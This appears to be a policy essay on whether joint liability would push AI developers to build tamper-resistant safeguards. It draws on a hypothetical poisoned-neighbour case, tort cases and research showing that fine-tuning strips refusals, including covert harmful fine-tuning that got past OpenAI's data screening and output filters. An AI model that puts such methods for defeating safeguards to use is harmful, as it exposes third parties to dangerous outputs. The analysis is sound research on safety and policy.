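# Joint liability and the incentive to build tamper-resistant AI safeguards

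## Who is involved when a modified model causes harm

When someone alters an AI model and the altered version injures a third party, a court has to decide who pays: the company that trained the original, whoever altered it, the business that deployed it, or several of them together. One option is joint-and-several liability, which lets the victim collect the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties. With AI models, that would often be the company that trained the original, because it tends to have the most money and be the easiest to find.

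The case for holding the original developer liable is that a company that expects to pay for harm caused by other people's changes to its model has a reason to build tamper-resistant safeguards. These are protections that keep working after someone changes the model, or are hard to remove. The argument is plausible, but there are many steps between the threat of liability and an engineering budget, and the incentive can fail at any of them.

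### One injury, told twice

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a chat model that refuses to explain how to make poisonous gas from household products. A small software firm trains the model further on a few thousand chats between garden-shop staff and their customers, to make it sound like a good shop assistant. A chain of garden centres then puts the modified model in its app. A customer asks how to get rid of wasps in the wall he shares with his neighbour. The model suggests mixing two off-the-shelf products, which the original model would have refused to do. The gas drifts through the wall and puts the neighbour in hospital.

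The company that trained the original is the upstream developer. The software firm is the modifier, the garden chain is the deployer, and the customer is the user. The neighbour is the victim, and she has never bought anything from any of them. That last detail matters to economists. As Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, explains, customers who know a product's risks will pay less for a risky one, so the market already punishes a careless maker to some extent. A stranger has no purchase to withhold. (One business can also fill several roles. The garden chain might have done the extra training itself.)

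Suppose first that the model is open-weight. The upstream developer publishes the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's answers, and anyone can download them. The software firm downloads them, trains the model further on rented computers and gives the modified weights to the garden chain. The upstream developer has no dealings with the firm and probably doesn't know it exists. The developer can't see the chats, test the modified model or switch it off. It could stop offering the original weights, but that wouldn't remove copies people had already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button".

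Now suppose the model is closed, so its weights never leave the developer's servers. The firm uploads its chats to a fine-tuning service, and the developer's machines train the model and process every question from a garden-centre customer. The developer can screen the chats, test the altered model before anyone uses it, filter its answers and end the firm's access. Its contract with the firm can also state who bears the loss.

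The risk from fine-tuning also applies to closed models whose developers sell fine-tuning access, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) counts most commercial offerings among these. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to covertly train GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, getting past both the inspection of the training data and the filters on inputs and outputs.

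The developer of a closed model can keep taking steps to protect people until the day of an accident, but the upstream developer of an open-weight model has to take nearly all of those steps before release and build them into the weights. The argument about tamper resistance therefore mostly concerns open-weight models, though not exclusively.

### Who the modifiers are

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, three researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, use the term "downstream developer" for anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise changes a model that someone else built. This includes changing the model's weights and adding software around them, such as software that lets the model run as an autonomous agent. Downstream developers range from hobbyists and academics to start-ups and multinationals, and some are malicious. Most do useful work. A medical firm, for example, knows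 things about medicine that an upstream developer doesn't, and adapting a finished model takes far less capital than training one.

Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest public site for sharing models, reported more than 2 million public models in March 2026. Independent or unaffiliated developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Hugging Face also counted over 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, or over 200,000 if every model tagged Qwen is included. By August, Alibaba's own figure was more than 300,000, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026).

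These counts overstate the number of people who change how a model behaves. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models. One of its examples is an IBM language model with 146 derivatives over five generations. Only five of the model's eighteen direct offspring were fine-tunes. The other thirteen were quantizations, which are copies that store the same weights less precisely so that they run on cheaper hardware.

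The number of successive modifications matters more for liability than the totals do. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models that have been through two or more rounds of modification, so "the modifier" may be several parties who don't know each other. Organisations may also adopt a publicly released fine-tuned model without repeating the original safety training, a supply-chain risk that *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) sets out to measure. Laufer and colleagues found that over successive generations of models, documentation gets shorter and licences drift from restrictive to permissive, sometimes departing from the parent model's terms. They also found that about a third of models have no documentation page.

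*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a chain in which one company supplies data, another trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it, a fourth deploys it and a user causes the harm. A victim's lawyer would have to reconstruct this chain, and the paper concludes that proving each party's proportional contribution is difficult under existing doctrine.

### How a modification raises the risk

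Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt with a desired answer, and the training adjusts the weights to make the desired answers more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a safeguard as a protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm. A safeguard can be trained into the weights, like a habit of refusing dangerous requests, or added around the model, like a filter that blocks certain answers. Whoever downloads an open-weight model decides whether to run a filter.

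According to Williams and colleagues, a modification can raise risk by weakening the safeguards or by making the model more capable.

People can weaken a model's safeguards deliberately or by accident. Someone who wants a model that will answer anything can fine-tune it on examples of compliance until it stops refusing, and current safeguards have so far held up poorly against this. In the garden-shop case, the weakening was accidental. The chats contained no harmful content, but they also contained no refusals, and the training objective did not penalize the model for ceasing to refuse. The adjustments that made it a better shop assistant could therefore disturb whatever had made it refuse.

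Experiments show that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) measures safety by the share of harmful test requests that a model answers unsafely, as judged by a second model. That share is close to zero by design in the original model, but it can rise after fine-tuning on data with no harmful content. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tested two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, made both models substantially less safe, though training on harmful examples reduced safety more. Both models are far smaller than the systems that worry people most, so the size of the effect may be different in those systems.

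The other route, adding capability, can also be cheap. Williams and colleagues draw on a 2023 study by Davidson and others, who estimated how much extra training compute would match the gain from various later improvements, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Most of the improvements helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many helped more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A safeguard that only preserves refusals doesn't stop a model from becoming better at chemistry. To prevent that, the upstream developer would need a safeguard that makes dangerous knowledge hard to put back in.

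In 2025 Williams and colleagues called verifiable examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce". They suggest that part of the reason may be that it is hard to prove a modification caused the harm, and they note that press coverage rarely asks whether the model behind an incident had been modified. Both explanations are reasonable, but there may also not have been much harm yet.

### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

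Under negligence, a party pays for harm only if it took less care than the law required. Care, as economists use the word, is the money, time or effort a party spends to make harm less likely. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Shavell calls negligence the dominant rule, with strict liability reserved mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

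Product liability law makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products. In the European Union this liability is strict, and *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) notes that the victim need not prove negligence. The recast Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the directive also applies to makers of defective components. A base model inside another company's app looks much like a component.

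The victim does have to show a defect, however, and under product law the defect traditionally must have existed when the product left the manufacturer. The garden-shop model refused to discuss poisonous gas when it was released. The neighbour would have to argue that the model was already defective then, because a few thousand innocent chats could erase that refusal.

### What a party that pays will spend

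The economic analysis of accidents starts from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*, he held that the main purpose of accident law is to reduce the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding them. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, disputes much of the book but credits it with a useful simplification, which is to find the "cheapest cost avoider" and make that party legally responsible.

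In mathematical form, let x be what a party spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident given that spending, and H the size of the harm. A party that must pay for the harm faces an expected total cost of

x + p(x)H

and chooses the x that makes this sum smallest. It goes on spending as long as another dollar of care takes more than a dollar off the expected harm, then stops. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives an example with H = 100. The last column shows what the party itself pays under negligence if courts require moderate care.

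| Care | Cost of care, x | Chance of accident, p(x) | Expected harm, p(x)H | Total, x + p(x)H | Own cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 6 |

A strictly liable party pays for both care and accidents, so it picks moderate care, which has the lowest total cost, at 13. High care would prevent more accidents, but it costs 3 more and reduces accident losses by only 2. Under negligence, the party also picks moderate care because that is the cheapest way to avoid liability. So in this simple model, both rules produce the same, best level of care.

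Negligence and strict liability create different incentives when courts can't see everything a party does. Under negligence, a party has reason to take only the kinds of care that a court will check. Shavell's example of something difficult to write into a negligence standard is research and development, which is largely what tamper resistance requires. A judge can find out whether a developer ran the usual safety tests, but will struggle to say how much it should have spent on an unsolved research problem. Strict liability avoids this difficulty because the developer bears the loss however much it spent, and so has reason to work out for itself how much to spend.

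The cheapest cost avoider in the garden-shop case is quite possibly the software firm, which could have checked after training whether the refusals had survived. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for finding and repairing such losses, is aimed at the developer who did the fine-tuning, as the party "best positioned to measure and repair the resulting drift". If the modifier stripped the refusals on purpose, however, it will take no care to prevent harm, which leaves the upstream developer as the likeliest party with both a reason and some means to do so. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* argues instead that if someone strips the guardrails from a model accessed through its developer's service, the developer's liability should shrink and that of the deployer or user should grow. This is appealing as a judgement about blame but weaker as a way to prevent accidents, because it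 puts liability on people who may be anonymous or unable to pay. The economic case for holding the upstream developer liable is strongest, though, when its safeguard faces a determined opponent.

### From a liability rule to a better safeguard

Three rules for dividing the neighbour's loss recur in this debate. Under joint-and-several liability, she can collect all of it from any liable party, and a party that pays more than its share can seek to recover the excess from the others, which is called contribution. Under proportionate liability, each party owes her only its own share. Under enterprise liability, the business whose activity created the risk bears the loss, whatever its share of the fault.

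None of these rules touches a model directly. For any of them to produce a stronger safeguard, all of the following have to hold:

1. The victim has to discover that a model was involved and find someone to sue. If victims managed this only half the time, a strictly liable party in Shavell's example would expect to pay 7.5 with no care and 8 with moderate care, and would do nothing. (Shavell's remedy is to scale damages up by the odds of escape, so that they double in this case.)
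2. The court has to hold the upstream developer answerable even though somebody else changed the model.
3. A large part of the bill has to stay with the developer, after any contribution from the other parties and whatever its contracts and insurance pass on.
4. The developer has to be able to pay. A party that can't, or that nobody can find or sue, is judgment-proof, and harm beyond its assets adds nothing to its reasons for care.
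5. Spending on safeguards has to lower p(x) by a worthwhile amount. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists tamper resistance for open-weight models as a research goal.
6. A better safeguard has to be the developer's cheapest way to shrink the expected bill. It could also keep its weights to itself, release a weaker model or spend the money on lawyers.

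## What tamper-resistant safeguards can do and what they cost

Liability can improve safeguards only if better ones are available. The safeguards a developer can use depend mostly on whether it keeps the model's weights private.

The developer of an open-weight model has two main options. It can filter dangerous material, such as instructions for making a weapon, out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Or it can let the model learn the material and then train the model to refuse to share it, in a way meant to survive later changes to the model.

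The developer of a closed model can do both, and can also check its customers' fine-tuning and monitor the model in use.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran an unusually thorough test of filtering training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on all the data and others on versions without text about biology that might help someone make a weapon.

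The filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two keywords from a list drawn from about 24,000 scientific documents on the subject. More than 91% of documents pass this stage. In the second, a small language model can check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The strictest version skips the second stage and removes every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training.

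The filtering took little computation. The second stage used an estimated 0.83% as much as training the model did, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. The percentage should be smaller for bigger models, because the computation needed for filtering grows with the amount of text, while the computation needed for training grows with both the amount of text and the size of the model. But a developer that wants to filter the training data of a model it has already trained has to pay for a new training run.

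The researchers measured the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on this test, against 25% for guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder version in which the model is never shown the options side by side, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

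They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models held up for 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights), more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that trains a finished model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing.

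O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps isn't very many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone able to run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They think good training text may be harder to get. The dataset they used cost its makers more than $200,000, including the test questions, and they suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to collect something suitable. If so, filtering makes dangerous knowledge expensive but not impossible to restore, which is still some protection.

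Filtering also has gaps that more money might not close. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. The researchers point out that someone who can find the abstract can also read it, so the model may not add much. Circuit breaking helped against supplied documents, but no combination of defences withstood supplied documents combined with fine-tuning. The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, which worked no better than filtering alone.

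A second gap is that filtering may not prevent bad behaviour. Other teams that filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests.

Filtering is a poor fit for the garden-shop case. The fact that two household products give off a poisonous gas when mixed appears on warning labels and in first-aid advice all over the internet. A filter that removed the fact would also remove the warning, and the shop assistant would then lack the information needed to identify its suggestion as dangerous. Filtering suits rare expert knowledge, such as how to handle a pathogen, which most everyday accidents don't involve.

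The models in this experiment were also small, were not trained as chatbots, and answered only short test questions. It is still unclear how well filtering holds up in a much larger model that can plan and use tools, and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro gives some reason for doubt.

### Training refusals to last

Most proposed defences start from a finished model. One common approach simulates tampering during safety training. The developer makes a tampered copy, measures how readily it helps with harmful requests, and adjusts the original so that the next tampered copy will help less. Another approach makes harmful training also ruin the model's general ability, which leaves the attacker with nothing useful.

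Until recently, these defences were hard to compare because each team tested its own in its own way. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) put them through a common test in *TamperBench*. They subjected 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters to nine kinds of tampering, some innocent and some hostile, and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering to find the most damaging one. Five of the models were versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

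They scored harm from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests, and measured general ability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. They counted tampering only if the model lost no more than 10% of its general ability, because a badly damaged model may agree to harmful requests but be unable to give useful answers.

All 21 models failed. Each of them reached a harm score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. The results for the original Llama model and two of its hardened versions show what the defences achieved:

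| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | General ability before tampering | Worst harm score after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| CRL | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| TAR | 0.18 | 0.76 |

CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, did not reduce general ability but made almost no difference to the worst case. TAR, which simulates tampering during training, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model lost more than half its marks on the exam questions, partly because it failed to answer in the requested format. Few customers would want such a model, so TAR would cost the developer much more in lost business than in computing.

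Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. Two defences reduced the Llama models' general ability scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, about what guessing would score, and hostile tampering still produced an average harm score of at least 0.70. Four others left the average harm score after tampering within 0.04 of the score without a defence on two of the models. Early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters showed no sign that larger models are safer. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, likewise found that simple attacks often defeat such defences.

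The defences did better against mild tampering. After innocent fine-tuning, the average harm score was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. When Hossain and colleagues weakened the hostile attack considerably and tuned the defences to resist it, one defence cut a Qwen model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07, but cut a Llama model's only from 0.56 to 0.41.

Refusal training currently offers some protection against careless modifiers but very little against determined ones. This is a problem because the case for upstream liability is strongest when the modifier is determined. Filtering is more promising against determined modifiers, at least for rare knowledge, but *TamperBench* doesn't cover it because its experiments all concerned refusals.

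### Safeguards on the developer's own servers

A developer that runs the fine-tuning itself can use more defences. Hossain and colleagues describe some that mix safety examples into the customer's training data and others that repair the model after fine-tuning. Both require control over the fine-tuning process, which the developer of an open-weight model gives up on release.

The cheapest check is to screen the uploaded examples for harmful content, but this catches only crude attacks. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes a test with eight strong attacks from the research literature, all of which basic data screening would have missed. The paper proposes an auditing agent, an AI system that examines the customised model before release. Over more than 1,400 audits, the best version detected 56.2% of the adversarially fine-tuned models while wrongly flagging 1% of the benign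 ones.

Whether that is good depends on how rare hostile customers are. Suppose a fine-tuning service handles 10,000 jobs, ten of them hostile. The agent would catch five or six of the ten and also flag about 100 innocent customers. The developer would then have to review more than 100 cases to find the hostile ones, or turn away about 100 legitimate paying customers. That would be tolerable if it prevented a serious attack, but four or five hostile models would still get through.

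The agent struggled most with models that had accidentally become slightly less safe, as happened in the garden-shop case. Monitoring works better in such cases because a filter on the model's answers can detect instructions for making poisonous gas before a customer reads them, even if nobody has noticed that the model's refusals have weakened. Monitoring costs money every day the model is in use, and O'Brien and colleagues doubt that such filters will ever stop every attack, but the developer can improve them after each failure.

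One weakness of data filtering is that a filtered model can still use information that somebody supplies, but developers of closed models can make use of this. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could remove sensitive biology from the model and keep it in a separate library that the model would consult only for trusted users. A vaccine laboratory could then get the full service without it being open to anonymous customers. This wouldn't work for downloaded weights, because anyone can supply the missing documents.

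### What developers have done before releasing weights

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters, and said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the cyberattack material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

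The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains why it didn't cancel more. The model's hacking ability grew as Moonshot scaled up training, without Moonshot intending it. The company traced the ability to security material scattered through the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage. It removed both but kept the ordinary programming tasks. Someone who understands software well needs to learn little more to break it, and the same seems to be true of a model.

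The filter also differs from the one in *Deep Ignorance* because it could only affect what the model learned in later training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so anything K3 already knew was still there. The comparison also measures only what the released model can do as it stands, not how it would respond to tampering. A modifier with its own security data might recover the missing points.

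The cuts don't seem to have hurt the product much. Constantin reports a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. This may be because Moonshot removed little. According to Maier, Moonshot said it wanted to keep open weights from extending the overall frontier of cyber ability, where it said closed models were still ahead. It also argued that open access also helps defenders.

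Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous somebody else could make it, rather than how safe it was on release. The company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the results with other models (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the "High" danger threshold in the company's risk framework. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than existing open models. These findings contributed to the decision to release. In the conference version of the paper, Wallace et al. (2026) conclude that the net new harm from releasing the model is limited.

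This kind of test complements liability for modified models because it estimates the harm for which the developer might have to pay. But it doesn't make the model harder to modify, and a developer that finds the estimated harm acceptable can release the model with no tamper resistance.

Governments have also begun to test models before their weights are released. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly examined Kimi K3, which Moonshot already offered as a service and planned to release as open weights within days. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focuses on the model's cyber abilities and gives 27 July as the latest date for the open release, eleven days after the model first came out. With so little time left, a developer could postpone the release or go ahead,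 but it could hardly retrain a model of that size.

### How much risk each dollar removes

Shavell's table gives the reduction in accident risk from each increase in care, but nobody has a table like that for tamper resistance. The burden of filtering is reasonably clear, at under 1% of training compute in the one detailed example. The benefit depends on who wants to remove the safeguard and how much they are prepared to spend.

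The harm a safeguard prevents can depend heavily on the budgets of serious attackers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to restore a dangerous ability. Of these, 950 are just curious, would spend at most $1,000 each, and would cause $1,000 of expected harm each. The other 50 are serious and would cause $1 million each. The total expected harm is $50.95 million. The developer then adds a safeguard that costs $50,000 to defeat, which deters all the curious people. If the serious ones have budgets of $200,000 each, the safeguard prevents $950,000 of expected harm, less than 2% of the total. If their budgets are only $20,000 each, it deters them too and prevents all of the expected harm.

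The same safeguard, at the same cost to the developer, is nearly worthless in one case and close to perfect in the other, and the developer can't easily tell which case it is in. O'Brien and colleagues say that the link between the effort put into collecting dangerous training data and the damage that data does is poorly understood.

The example also overstates the protection a safeguard provides, because it assumes that every attacker has to pay separately to remove it. Once one person has restored the dangerous ability and published the modified weights, everyone else can download them. A safeguard that makes tampering more expensive therefore has to deter the best-funded person who is willing to share the result.

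Attackers put off by the trimmed Kimi model's lower score can switch to another open model. Constantin reports that, by Moonshot's count, the rival DeepSeek V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the hacking tasks, more than the trimmed Kimi. Moonshot's cuts may therefore reduce the harm done with Kimi, and so the damages Moonshot might have to pay, without much reducing the number of cyberattacks. A developer facing liability has reason to prevent harm traceable to its own model, while the public wants less harm from any model. These interests align most closely when a model is clearly ahead of the other open models, or when every developer faces the same rule.

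Money spent on safeguards probably prevents more harm per dollar when the harm is accidental. The software firm in the garden-shop case wasn't trying to defeat the safeguards and wouldn't have switched to another model to get fewer refusals. A defence would only have needed to survive a few thousand innocent chats. Even modest improvements like CRL's might pay for themselves here, although a drop from 0.35 to 0.26 still leaves many harmful answers.

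### What a buyer or a court could check

Open weights have an advantage as evidence because anyone can download the model, tamper with it under controlled conditions and see what happens. An expert witness could do so years after an accident, on exactly the model the developer released.

Such a test can only prove that a safeguard is weak. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst case, because someone else may find a better attack. The results depend heavily on the tester's effort. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that the inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while outside testers find that the best defences withstand several hundred. A company choosing between two base models would be unwise to rely on the makers' figures.

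Common tests should help, because a court could ask how a model scored on a recognised test, much as it might ask about a crash test. *TamperBench* is one such test, and *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) adds a framework that tracks a model throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after. But a developer that knows the test in advance can train for it, and a safeguard tuned to known attacks may do poorly against new ones.

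Claims about training data are harder for outsiders to check. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers said they filtered harmful material, but none explained precisely what they had removed, how they had removed it, or how well the filtering had worked. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a collection of dangerous text could help people who want to cause harm. For that reason, O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had filtered out, though they published their models and code.

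Kimi K3.1 Pro presents a similar problem. Outsiders can test the released model, but they can't confirm how much the cuts achieved because the 90.5% figure comes from a version that Moonshot didn't release. Maier suggests that other developers report the same comparison, which would at least give buyers something to compare.

An outside reviewer can fill part of the gap. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method OpenAI used to estimate how dangerous a modified gpt-oss could become. It worked from an early draft of the paper and other information the company supplied, and did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether releasing the weights was a good idea. A court can use a review like this to judge whether a developer's test was sensible, but not to establish whether the model was safe.

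Outsiders can't examine a closed model's safeguards without the developer's help. But the developer has records, and may be able to produce the customer's training data, the results of its own checks and the exchange that led to the accident. The publisher of an open-weight model has no comparable records.

Shavell's point that negligence copes badly with research therefore applies more to lasting refusals than to filtering. A court could find out whether a developer filtered its data, and could put a rough price on doing so. For lasting refusals it would have no standard to apply, since the best published methods either fail or ruin the model. (Whether leaving out a safeguard makes a model legally defective is a separate question.)

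### How long the protection lasts

A developer can repair a closed model's safeguards the day after someone defeats them, but can't change the safeguards in an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Attackers can try to remove those safeguards as many times as they like, and they get better tools and share what they learn over time. The developer can publish an improved version, but attackers will keep using the old one.

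For this reason, tests at release tend to overstate how well a safeguard will hold up later, even if it withstood every attack known at the time. A developer deciding how much to spend has to guess how the safeguard will perform against attacks that nobody has invented yet, over a period in which the developer may still be liable. Filtering probably stays effective longer than refusal training, because restoring missing knowledge takes data as well as technique. But the data may also get cheaper, particularly if other AI models can help write it.

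A safeguard also loses value as other models improve. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind closed ones, and in 2026 Hossain and colleagues estimated that the best were only several months behind. At that pace, an ability available only through a monitored service in January may be downloadable by the end of the year. Once a comparable open model is released without the safeguard, a determined attacker has no need for the protected one.

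Tamper-resistant safeguards may therefore give a developer months of protection against attackers. With careless modifiers, the safeguards may need to last for years. A software firm that has built its product on an old model may keep using it that long because it works and changing it would be a nuisance, and the firm's customers will need the refusals to hold throughout.

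## When the original developer answers for a modified model

The rules for dividing a loss affect an upstream developer only if a court would hold it liable. In the garden-shop case, the neighbour could claim that the developer was negligent or supplied a defective product. The developer would reply that the model was safe when it was released and that somebody else modified it.

For decades, makers of industrial machines have argued in American courts that they are not liable for injuries that occurred after owners took off the safety guards. Those cases are probably the best guide to how a court would treat a model whose refusals have been removed.

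### Whether a model is a product

American product liability covers products that are sold or otherwise distributed commercially, and courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal court in Florida held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot built on a large language model was a product. A California court had decided in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, though it let the negligence claims against them proceed. Ramakrishnan reviews these decisions in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* and argues that product liability would leave gaps when models are released openly, even if every court agreed that models were products.

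The difficulty is the requirement of commercial distribution. A developer that gives away its weights to win business for something else it sells has arguably distributed them commercially, but one with no such motive almost certainly hasn't. Moonshot sells access to models whose weights it also publishes, so it would struggle to deny a commercial purpose, while a university might easily deny one. Two developers could therefore release models with equally fragile safeguards, and only one would face a product claim.

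Courts could drop the requirement, but they would then hold people liable whom nobody wants to hold liable. Everyone in the chain that distributes a defective product can be liable for it, including those who had no part in making it. Ramakrishnan imagines a hobbyist who downloads a free model, builds it into an app and puts the app online. If giving away weights counts as distributing a product, so does giving away the app, and the hobbyist would be liable for the developer's defect. Judges could make an exception for the hobbyist, but each exception would make the law harder to predict.

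Closed models can fall outside product liability too. If someone steals the weights and removes the safeguards, the developer has neither sold nor distributed anything.

### Whether the developer owed the victim any care

In American negligence law, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care, even if they sold nothing. The duty therefore covers models whose weights were stolen or released for free. Judges make exceptions on policy grounds, especially when someone else causes the harm by misusing an ordinary product. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that their customers have valid driving licences. But in 2008 the Florida Supreme Court recognised that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use.

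The garden-shop model looks more like the car, because nearly everyone who fine-tunes such a model has ordinary reasons, while a model that can give someone step-by-step help with handling a pathogen looks more like the anthrax.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that obtains a model's weights and carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases. A wrong diagnosis then harms a patient. Ramakrishnan thinks the university may properly be liable, but that no court would hold the original developer strictly liable unless the developer had some reason to expect carelessness. People can adapt a general-purpose model in so many ways that its developer can't foresee most of them, and insurers would struggle to price the risk. Courts have used similar reasoning to protect makers of sound components that other companies build into defective products.

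Ramakrishnan also rejects the view, held by some in the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse or modification of their models. He prefers negligence because judges can adjust the duty to the circumstances, and he leaves the exact limits of that duty open. As a result, a developer deciding what to spend on safeguards can't know in advance which modifications it has to guard against.

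### A hole in the safety gate

In 1971 Gerald Robinson, aged 17, had been working at a plastics factory for about three weeks when a machine's moulds closed on his hand. The manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, had fitted the machine with a safety gate and electrical switches that stopped it from running while the gate was open. But the factory made beads on a continuous nylon cord, and the closed gate left no room for the cord, so the factory cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window.

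Reed-Prentice knew about this practice. Its representatives had seen the same hole in machines it had earlier sold the factory, and it complained in writing about the cutting but refused to change the design. At trial, an expert described two modifications that would have made the work safe. The cheaper one, a pair of buttons that kept both of the operator's hands occupied, cost $200 according to the dissenting judge, while the machine cost $28,000.

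In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co*, the jury put 40% of the liability on the manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, but New York's highest court dismissed the claim. Cooke (1980) wrote for the majority that manufacturers don't have to make their products "impossible to abuse". If a third party makes a safe product dangerous by destroying a key safety feature, the manufacturer isn't responsible, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". Cooke acknowledged that workers' compensation law often prevents an injured employee from suing the employer who created the danger, but he didn't regard that as a reason to make the manufacturer pay instead.

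Someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its refusals is doing much the same thing as the bead factory. A court that followed *Robinson* would rule for the upstream developer even if the developer had expected the removal and could have prevented it for less than 1% of the price. The economic case for upstream liability is strongest when the modifier acts on purpose and can't pay, but *Robinson* rules out liability in that situation.

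Courts elsewhere have been stricter with manufacturers. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, cite a 1995 Ohio decision under which a product can be defective if its manufacturer failed to design against a foreseeable misuse. A developer whose weights are available everywhere has to account for the states with stricter rules.

### Guards that come off and guards that wear out

*Robinson* has limits even in New York. *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* involved a forklift accident, described in a lower-court dissent. A paper company had taken the removable overhead guards off two of its eight forklifts so that they could enter lorries, and it told staff to use those two only for loading and unloading. On a clerk's instructions, Pablo Lopez used one of them to fetch a pallet from a high stack in the warehouse, and a roll of paper fell on his head.

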